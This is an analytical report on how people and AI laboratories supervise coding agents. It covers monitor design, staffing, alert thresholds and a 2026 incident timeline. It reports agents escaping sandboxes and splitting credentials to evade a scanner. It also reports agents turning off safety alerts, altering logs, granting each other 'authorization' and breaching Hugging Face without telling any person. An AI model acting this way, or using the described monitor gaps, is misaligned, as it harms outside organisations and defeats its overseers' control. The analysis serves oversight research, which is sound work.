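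Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, so these percentages don't mean that one manually approved session in 16 ends in serious harm. The comparison also depends on how often the pipeline flags each kind of session, which Anthropic's article doesn't report. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then 100,000 sessions of each kind would produce 63 flagged cases of serious harm under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Auto mode would have more flagged cases of serious harm per session whenever the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

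These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and some may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's product blog, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manually approved sessions will more often put a production database at risk, however well users review the prompts.

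The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, so access to production systems may not explain all of it. However, Anthropic does not report checking the model's grades against human judgement. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that manual approval, as people practise it, is safer than auto mode, but the ratio between the two percentages is a poor estimate of how much their safety differs. Anthropic could get a better estimate by randomly choosing which new accounts start in auto mode, then counting serious harm in a random sample of sessions from both groups.

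### What developers say they do

Usage data shows what people click but not what they look at. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 12 used agents every day. They described four kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What developers do | What makes it hard |
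|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Write standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | The agent sometimes ignores them |
| Planning with the agent | Revise its plan, split up the task, write a sample of the code | Developers can't tell how much detail it needs |
| Watching it work | Glance at logs, stop it if necessary | Its stated reasons can be confidently wrong |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code, run tests | The code is unfamiliar, and every fix needs another review |

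Most of the developers never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did look at it or at the logs only skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. Crude signs, such as an unusually long run, often drew their attention. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

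These accounts weaken Anthropic's argument that more frequent interruptions indicate active monitoring. A developer who ignores an agent until it has run for too long, then stops it, also adds to the interruption rate. But 17 people are too few to show how common this is, and developers who now give agents longer tasks may watch them more.

The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right. Another gave two agents the same prompt and trusted the answers more when they agreed, though agreement is weaker evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

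The developers took more care when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Vorwerck's customers make similar distinctions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, usually runs three or four sessions in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to, but he reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they may be more careful, or more satisfied, than most.

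### Knowing what to look for

A person can check an agent's result and miss a serious fault in how the agent reached it. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin, so it passed the test. The team went through its steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with other flies.

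Reading everything an agent does isn't a practical way to supervise it. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where a president was born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check how they answered this one trivia question.

The laboratory's lead researcher looked for a few signs that would quickly reveal a problem. In a task about leg movements, he plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the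 plot still looks normal.

The team was testing agents and examined most of the evidence after each run, so these cases don't show how well people supervise agents as they work. But they suggest why generic displays help so little. A software company can easily provide a scrolling log of tool calls, but the leg plot is useful only to someone who knows how flies walk.

### Agents that stop after a few steps

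Many companies avoid long unsupervised runs by building agents that stop early. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and conducted 20 case studies between April and November 2025. The survey covered 86 systems in regular use or pilots. Among the 60 whose builders answered, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five.

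In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent worked within a structure that people had set in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks. Another investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Some teams have an AI model rate its confidence in each answer, then send experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment.

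Waiting for a person causes these companies relatively few problems. Of the 53 systems with data on response times, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. Some process requests in batches overnight.

However, a short run doesn't prove that anyone supervises the agent carefully. About 93% of the systems serve people directly, so the intervention may often consist of a user reading an answer and asking for something else. Builders also limited the number of steps for other reasons, including slow responses and unpredictable planning. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The teams were also using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well behind the strongest models available, so companies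 may since have allowed longer runs.

### From approving to watching

The usage data is good evidence that many people stop approving each action. It is much weaker evidence that they watch the agent instead.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who spent all their time watching one session at a time would see at most a sixth of that activity. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

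*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports another figure from the company, that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Human attention is therefore scarce under both arrangements, since agents that ask for help have to wait and most of those that don't work unobserved.

Anthropic's employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring whole pipelines of them. This is still supervision on the loop, but it differs from following one agent's trajectory because the supervisor sees mainly what the tools select. Even an attentive supervisor may therefore miss an action that the tools leave out.

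Anthropic is an unusual employer, and most companies probably have far fewer agents per person. However, Shinde's *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* reports that more than 35% of the 9,700 Claude users surveyed for an Anthropic study expected AI to be able to handle most of their work within a year.

Some sessions already run with nobody on the loop. The engineer at Nuro once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left three sets of proposed code changes for him to review in the morning. This can be sensible when the agent only proposes changes, and Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright. But if the agent had done something harmful at 11 p.m., he might not have found out until the next day.

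Interruptions show only the problems that users noticed, so Anthropic would need additional data to learn how often people watch the sessions they auto-approve. Claude Code could record whether a session was on screen while the agent worked. Reviewers could then examine a sample of sessions that went wrong and count the actions the agent took between its first mistake and the user's response.

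## How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

AI laboratories are short of human attention too, because their own engineers use agents that can reach the companies' code, research systems and safeguards. OpenAI has described its response in the most detail. In March 2026, it disclosed that an AI monitor had been reading its internal coding agents' sessions for five months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests that no such monitor covered. By November, OpenAI claimed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) to monitor every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

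### Seven alerts a day

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the March system. After an agent finished a session, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole trajectory, including the chain of thought and tool call results. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it gave any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level and alerted staff. The Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the cases the monitor escalated. Nobody read the other sessions, and OpenAI says this also helps protect employees' privacy.

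In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. That is about seven alerts a day, and staff triggered many of them by deliberately provoking the agents to test them. No real work triggered an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

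If each alert took an hour to investigate, two people could handle them all, since an employee who reviews for 33 hours a week works about 715 hours in five months. But two people can't cover nights and weekends. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, and at seven alerts a day, whoever is on duty would spend less than a third of the time investigating. With so few alerts, staffing depends mainly on how quickly OpenAI wants someone to respond.

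The number of alerts depends on the monitor's threshold. Suppose the monitor read 20 million trajectories, or about 133,000 a day. If it escalated one in 1,000 instead of one in 20,000, staff would receive 133 alerts a day. At an hour each, these would keep between five and six reviewers busy around the clock. If reviewers are busy no more than 70% of the time, as in the earlier staffing examples, that would take eight seats and about 40 employees, even though the agents' behavior had not changed. A small review team can therefore reflect either well-behaved agents or a monitor that escalates very little.

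### A weak test of what the monitor misses

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported through other channels, as well as some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The extra incidents are good evidence that the monitor is useful, but catching the reported ones is much weaker evidence that it misses few incidents. If employees reported ten incidents, for example, a monitor that catches only 74% of incidents would have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all ten.

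Employees also report what they can see, such as a deleted file or an odd command, and a monitor is likely to spot the same things. Both might miss an agent that hid what it had done. Tarre reports that OpenAI accepts it can't yet confidently measure what share of cases its monitor misses on real traffic. In a separate test, the monitor caught every case where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real work in several respects.

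The March system was better suited to finding faults that recur. One agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, disguising what it was doing, before it settled on a permitted method. The alert came too late to affect that session, but staff found that OpenAI's own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior. Rewording them made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them.

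### A monitor that can pause the session

Reading a session after it ends is a poor way to supervise an agent that works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built for such long tasks. An employee told the model to post some results only on Slack, the workplace chat service, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then made the submission.

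In another session, the model split a login credential into fragments so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access to the model. Because each step could look acceptable by itself, the company restored access with a monitor that reads the model's actions as they accumulate and assesses where they are heading. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

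Under this arrangement, the user is at most on the loop while the agent runs, and in the loop once the monitor pauses it. The main disadvantage compared with a permission prompt is that some of the suspicious steps may already have run before the pause. The advantage is that the user has a reason to examine all the work so far. In the tax-fix session, only a pause before the deletion could have saved the colleague's code, for example when the agent remarked that the branch looked abandoned.

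It also leaves the decision to the person who wants the task finished. The alert should make that person more careful than Anthropic's testers were, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its employees resume a paused session or how often resuming is the right decision.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated every miss as low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which had no effect because it timed out. The low rating was partly due to luck, since a rating based on what the command could have done would have been higher.

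OpenAI has since tuned the monitor to interrupt people less, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. The blogger thezvi objects to the wider approach in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, arguing that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The objection is strongest for failures unlike any in the replayed set. It is a poor reason to go without a monitor in the meantime, because the patches still prevent the failures they were built for.

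### What changed after July

OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations where the July incident began. In March the company had said that under 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, but that figure applied only to internal coding and did not show whether more dangerous kinds of work were monitored.

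In August OpenAI said its monitoring covered "a significant majority" of internal coding use. Outside reviewers later found that about 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unread between May and July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article.

OpenAI announced new rules on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Eight days later, in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI confirmed the wider monitoring, the alerts and the duty to pause, and said that automatic shutdown was still under development. It gave updates on 29 October and 18 November. Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describe the October update.

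| Commitment in August | Position by October or November |
|---|---|
| Monitor all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the newer GPT-6 Astra with tools | OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools |
| Aim to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern | High-priority alerts typically arrive within 15 minutes, where paging is switched on |
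| Page staff day or night for the most severe alerts | Only frontier training can page staff at any hour |
| Staff pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false | Some critical alerts can also pause the activity automatically |
| Build a way to stop evaluations when nobody responds | Still in progress |

Paging has fallen furthest short of the commitments. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from sending pages around the clock for all its work. Outside frontier training, OpenAI sends pages only during working hours, and it sends none for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In March, seven moderate alerts a day would have been easy to handle. The wider system evidently produces more false alarms than OpenAI is willing to wake people for, which suggests that staff attention now limits the system at least as much as computing does.

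The pause rule has a similar gap. Staff who examine an alert and can't decide are expected to stop the activity. If nobody examines the alert, the activity continues unless it is one of those that pause automatically. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if no one dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that exists, most of this supervision has the usual weakness of keeping a person on the loop, which is that the agent continues working even when nobody is watching.

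### From a probe to a person

The October system uses a little computing on everything and much more on the few cases that look serious. NDTV Profit describes four layers:

1. Probes, the small classifiers that use a model's own activations, look for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms, and also forwards a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Frontier training and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer.
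2. An AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
3. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents that may need intervention, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
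4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

The random sample is a sensible but slow check on the probes. If the probes couldn't detect a recurring fault, it would have to occur about 45 times for the sample to have a 90% chance of including at least one case. The second-layer model would still have to recognise it.

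The fourth layer may help human reviewers more than another AI opinion would. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who obtained independent evidence of a defect usually fixed it, and network logs don't depend on the agent's account of itself. But reviewers who receive a finished investigation may accept its conclusion without checking, especially if most of the alerts they see are false.

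For frontier training and internal coding, the second layer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes between checks. If a check comes 30 minutes after an action, the alert takes 15 minutes to reach staff, and they use their full 30 minutes to decide, the agent will have worked for another 75 minutes. At 60 tool calls an hour, that is 75 more actions.

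Responses can be much faster. In September the monitors flagged, within 15 minutes, a model in training that had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September case is better evidence because it happened live, whereas OpenAI had closely studied the July agents' behaviour before the replay and knew what its monitors needed to find.

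In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running models) that it monitors, though the percentage varies considerably between workloads. That is close to the relative cost in the earlier long-session example of checking every call with a monitor at a fifth of the agent's price. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

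Outside experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July intrusion cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding staff time.

Customers get a different version of the system for some uses of the most capable models. It can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. NDTV Profit notes that the system does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. A company that uses these models therefore has to supply its own reviewers, or accept that only the person who started the agent will see the alert.

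### Letting outsiders test the monitor

Between 21 July and 11 August, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to test its internal monitoring. In this "embedded evaluation", the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

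Employee reports were very unlikely to reveal that weakness, because an employee would have to know what the monitor had failed to read. Two researchers found it in three weeks, which makes the earlier claim that the monitor caught every reported incident seem even less reassuring.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Diario TI reports that METR corrected this account a week later, when it emerged that one fix was still in progress. The evaluators haven't verified the fixes. They tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings don't cover the expanded version.

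The terms of access also limit what the public can learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive material. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker or enter a future model's training data. But METR and Redwood could publish how many weaknesses they found, how serious each was and how long OpenAI took to fix it without explaining how to exploit them.

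### Models that check their own kind

Using OpenAI's strongest model to monitor OpenAI's agents carries two risks. If a model had learned to work against its developers, a copy of that model might deliberately not report it. Even without such intent, the copy could share the agent's blind spots. If training has taught both to treat an access error as an obstacle to overcome, the monitor may classify an action as a clever workaround when a security engineer would consider it a violation.

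A member of OpenAI's monitoring team has replied that the misbehaviour seen so far comes mainly from agents pursuing task completion too single-mindedly, and that several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory. This is a reasonable answer for current agents, because a model that pursues only its own task has no evident reason to protect another copy.

Extra monitors add more when they make different mistakes, as is also true when a person and an AI check the same action. Models from one company, trained in similar ways, probably share some mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and language models tend to miss different things, so mixing methods may help more than adding another model from the same family. In frontier training and internal coding, skipping the probes allows closer reading but loses that second kind of check.

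A more independent monitor can be a weaker one. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases in OpenAI's tests than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind. Outsiders can't tell whether running all three would be worthwhile without the detection rates or a count of the cases that only Terra or Luna caught.

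Independence also requires that agents can't tamper with the monitor. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts for a monitoring system.

### When the reasoning is harder to read

All of these systems get much of their evidence from the chain of thought, which is useful only while models write down what they intend to do. In March there were encouraging signs that models have little control over what they write there. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers asked models, for example, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their chain of thought. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

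A model that can't keep a single word out of its reasoning would probably struggle to hide a plan there. This isn't certain, because following an artificial instruction differs from hiding something the model has its own reason to hide. Results also varied widely between models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 36.1% of the time.

The trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it takes "very seriously" the decrease in Astra's monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company adds that similar declines in future models would probably soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse Astra's increased control over its chain of thought,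 and whether monitors based on activations could make up for some of the lost monitorability.

When an agent's reasoning becomes less informative, monitors can still read its commands, but they lose the earliest warnings. In the tax-fix session, the record would still show the deletion but might not include the remark about an abandoned branch. A monitor that relies only on commands has to block harmful ones before they run, or it will often detect harm only after it has happened. If Astra's successors continue the trend, laboratories will need more blocking monitors for irreversible actions and will get less value from reviewing sessions afterward.

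Penalising a model in training when a monitor finds misconduct in its chain of thought can teach the model to hide the misconduct instead of giving it up, an effect OpenAI has observed. For this reason, according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training session, and keeps the session in the training data. An agent that cheated successfully may therefore keep the reward for cheating, so other parts of training have to discourage the behaviour. OpenAI says it is improving the systems that do this.

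OpenAI said in November that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Those evaluations will protect its oversight only if a poor result can delay a model.

### What the laboratories leave out

Tarre called the March disclosure a rare look at how a leading developer oversees its own agents, and comparable figures from other companies are still hard to find. The probe-based monitors from Google DeepMind and Anthropic target misuse by people, and neither addresses models that learn to evade the probes, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out. Anthropic's figures for auto mode do cover agents' actions, but they describe a product feature and don't show who at Anthropic reviews sessions run by the company's own agents.

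OpenAI's disclosures are fuller, yet they still leave out most of what the staffing calculations need:

| Question | What OpenAI has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How many reviewers does the work require? | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months under the March system | Later alert numbers, and minutes spent on each alert |
| Who does the reviewing? | The names of two teams | Headcount, hours, shift patterns and training |
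| How many alerts are real? | False alarms restrict paging | Precision |
| How much do the monitors miss? | Replays, and a perfect score on an easier test | Miss rates on realistic tests |
| What does monitoring cost? | Roughly 20% of the computing monitored | Total spending on computing and wages |

Similar gaps drew criticism after OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on the July incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), much of the commentary concerned what the reports left out, including why OpenAI lacked better monitoring.

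Laboratories have a fair reason to withhold exact thresholds and the kinds of behaviour their monitors miss, because a capable model might use that information to avoid detection. They have much less reason to withhold the number of reviewers on duty at night, the length of their shifts or the median time they spend on an alert. Those figures would do little to help an agent hide, and they would let outsiders check whether a laboratory that promises to respond within 30 minutes has enough reviewers to do so.

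## What incidents in 2026 show about detection and response

A company whose agents do serious damage may have to publish response times it would otherwise keep private. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave times to the minute for many of its agents' actions and some of its staff's responses, so outsiders can compare the two.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. Nobody approved their actions and no monitor read their reasoning, so people were out of the loop for individual agents' actions. People were nominally on the loop for the network, where a cybersecurity tool looked for unusual activity and on-call staff investigated its alerts.

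### Ten weeks from first note to attribution

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal software server | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the server | A network alert led staff to the test, and they advised that it need not stop |
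| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity put the server out of action | Staff found the intrusion, took the server offline and later rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI had allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
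| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that people at OpenAI had already seen the two behaviours that made the July attack possible in late May. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June found for a second time that agents were using the server as a message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July still didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

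Those leaders therefore treated the outage as a security flaw in one server and fixed that flaw. The earliest test runs that outside investigators examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet three hours later.

All three alerts came on weekends, one on a Saturday in June and two on Sundays in July. Staff responded each time, so their absence doesn't explain the delays. OpenAI has since built monitoring that, as of October, could page staff at any hour only about frontier training. A weekend alert from that system about a test like this one might wait until Monday.

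### None of the agents told a person

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

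Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. A few refused to join in, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but they didn't alert a person either.

With a reporting tool, one of the agents that refused might have alerted OpenAI. The tool would cost very little, and OpenAI would have needed a report from only one of the 1,200 agents. But nobody has tested whether agents in this situation would use it, and over 90% of those established on the board before the attack quickly joined in.

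The agents also set up approval rules among themselves. One agent stopped on the grounds that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. In a separate case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and treated their silence as consent. This is the same as the timed-out permission prompt in the first section, but with no human involved. A monitor that finds "authorization arrived" in a transcript therefore has to check who gave the authorisation.

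### Thirteen hours against eight days

The agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). OpenAI's next alert came about 188 hours after that first command.

Even that alert was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not their attack on Hugging Face. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked credentials in response to its own break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

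Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Hugging Face did better even though, unlike OpenAI, it couldn't read the agents' reasoning. It cut them off about two days after their first command. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* attributes the detection to software that looked for unusual behaviour by combining signals many security teams would dismiss as noise. The record to be analysed contained more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

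Hugging Face also had some luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face cut off the rest. With a two-day response, the agents might have done much more damage if the coordinators had kept running.

On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the agents' runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own cybersecurity monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. One agent solved its assigned test problem three minutes before the shutdown began.

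Stopping everything took much longer. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported all work with the responsible family of models shut down by 23 July. Six days later it found and shut down another version that was still running.

### Would the new monitor have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor probably would have detected something, because there were hundreds of agents and they wrote openly about cheating and about attacking a company outside their task. Even if it had flagged only one in ten of the 1,200 agents on the board, it would have raised 120 alerts from a single test.

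But OpenAI improved its monitor for its investigation, making it better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that improvement went into the deployed monitor, or how an earlier version would have performed. METR didn't check the claim, because its own investigation didn't cover how effective safeguards were.

A further objection is that investigators can easily find a suspicious passage once they know which trajectory to read. At the time, staff would have received it among alerts from every other monitored session, and OpenAI's retrospective reviews alone covered millions of sessions. Suspicious passages are even harder to pick out in ExploitGym, where agents are supposed to write about breaking into software. Suppose OpenAI monitored 30,000 agents in the test and the monitor wrongly paged staff about one in 200. Staff would get 150 false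 pages, which would take 75 hours to review if they spent the full 30 minutes allowed on each.

The objection is strongest for the first few agents. Once dozens of agents in the same test were talking to each other, the alerts would have been harder to dismiss than a single alert, but only if somebody saw them together. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. At ten seconds each, one person would have needed three hours and 18 minutes to read them all. But a reviewer who knew that agents in this test were supposed to work alone could have recognized the problem from a single message.

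Staff also have to judge what an alert means. On 27 June they received a genuine alert, traced it to the right test and found the message board, but let the test continue. An alert on 10 July could have ended the same way. OpenAI's replay tests whether a monitor would detect the behaviour, but not what staff would have decided. Under a later rule, staff must pause the activity unless they can show the alert is false. This would probably have helped more in June than a better monitor, because that alert was real. However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a network scan might not have qualified.

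METR's researchers had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them several million tokens long. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The researchers therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A Sol-based monitor may do better, because looking for violations is a narrower job than summarising a transcript, but it could still accept the agent's excuse.

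The records may also be unreliable. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. METR found altered tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs or different periods, but a company that relies on after-the-fact monitoring needs to know which applies. METR also found that the agents' preparations for this tampering remained visible, so an attentive monitor could have noticed them.

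In this case, OpenAI's tools detected a network scan, a failing server and unusual use of credentials, and Hugging Face noticed odd behaviour on its servers. None of the alerts came from reading a trajectory, partly because of which monitors were switched on. Even so, companies that add monitors to read what agents write have reason to keep watching networks and servers, especially as newer models' reasoning becomes less informative.

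### Three other cases

Anthropic disclosed publicly in July that its models had breached three organisations. To judge the company's oversight, outsiders would also need to know when each breach began, what raised the first alarm and how long the agents kept access after that alarm.

In June, an agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people. No one could respond until people learned of it in August, at least a month later, and the first reports came in September. A permission prompt might have prevented the access, but a reviewer on the loop could have helped only if something had alerted them in June.

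In the UK AI Security Institute's case, which covers 122 test runs, a human maintainer refused malicious code. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts, whoever submits them, so this one was in the loop whether or not the testers had planned it.

Maintainers have some advantages over the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 14% of dangerous commands. A maintainer can read the code, has no deadline for the agent's work and loses little by refusing. One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch malicious code, and those who receive hundreds of contributions from agents would soon face the same fatigue. But the case suggests that the owner of the affected system may be better placed to approve an agent's action than the person who started the agent.

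### Which failures more reviewers would have fixed

The Hugging Face case involved four different failures, and extra reviewers would have made a clear difference to only one of them.

| Failure | Example | Would more reviewers have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | No monitor read the agents' reasoning during the test | No, because nothing would have reached them |
| An alert nobody acted on | The late-May sighting and the alert of 27 June | Probably not, without a rule about when to stop |
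| An alert too late | The alert of 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut off the agents | Partly, by shortening the hours after the alert |
| No authority or means to stop the agents | Unclear powers to halt a test, and no quick way to find every run | No |

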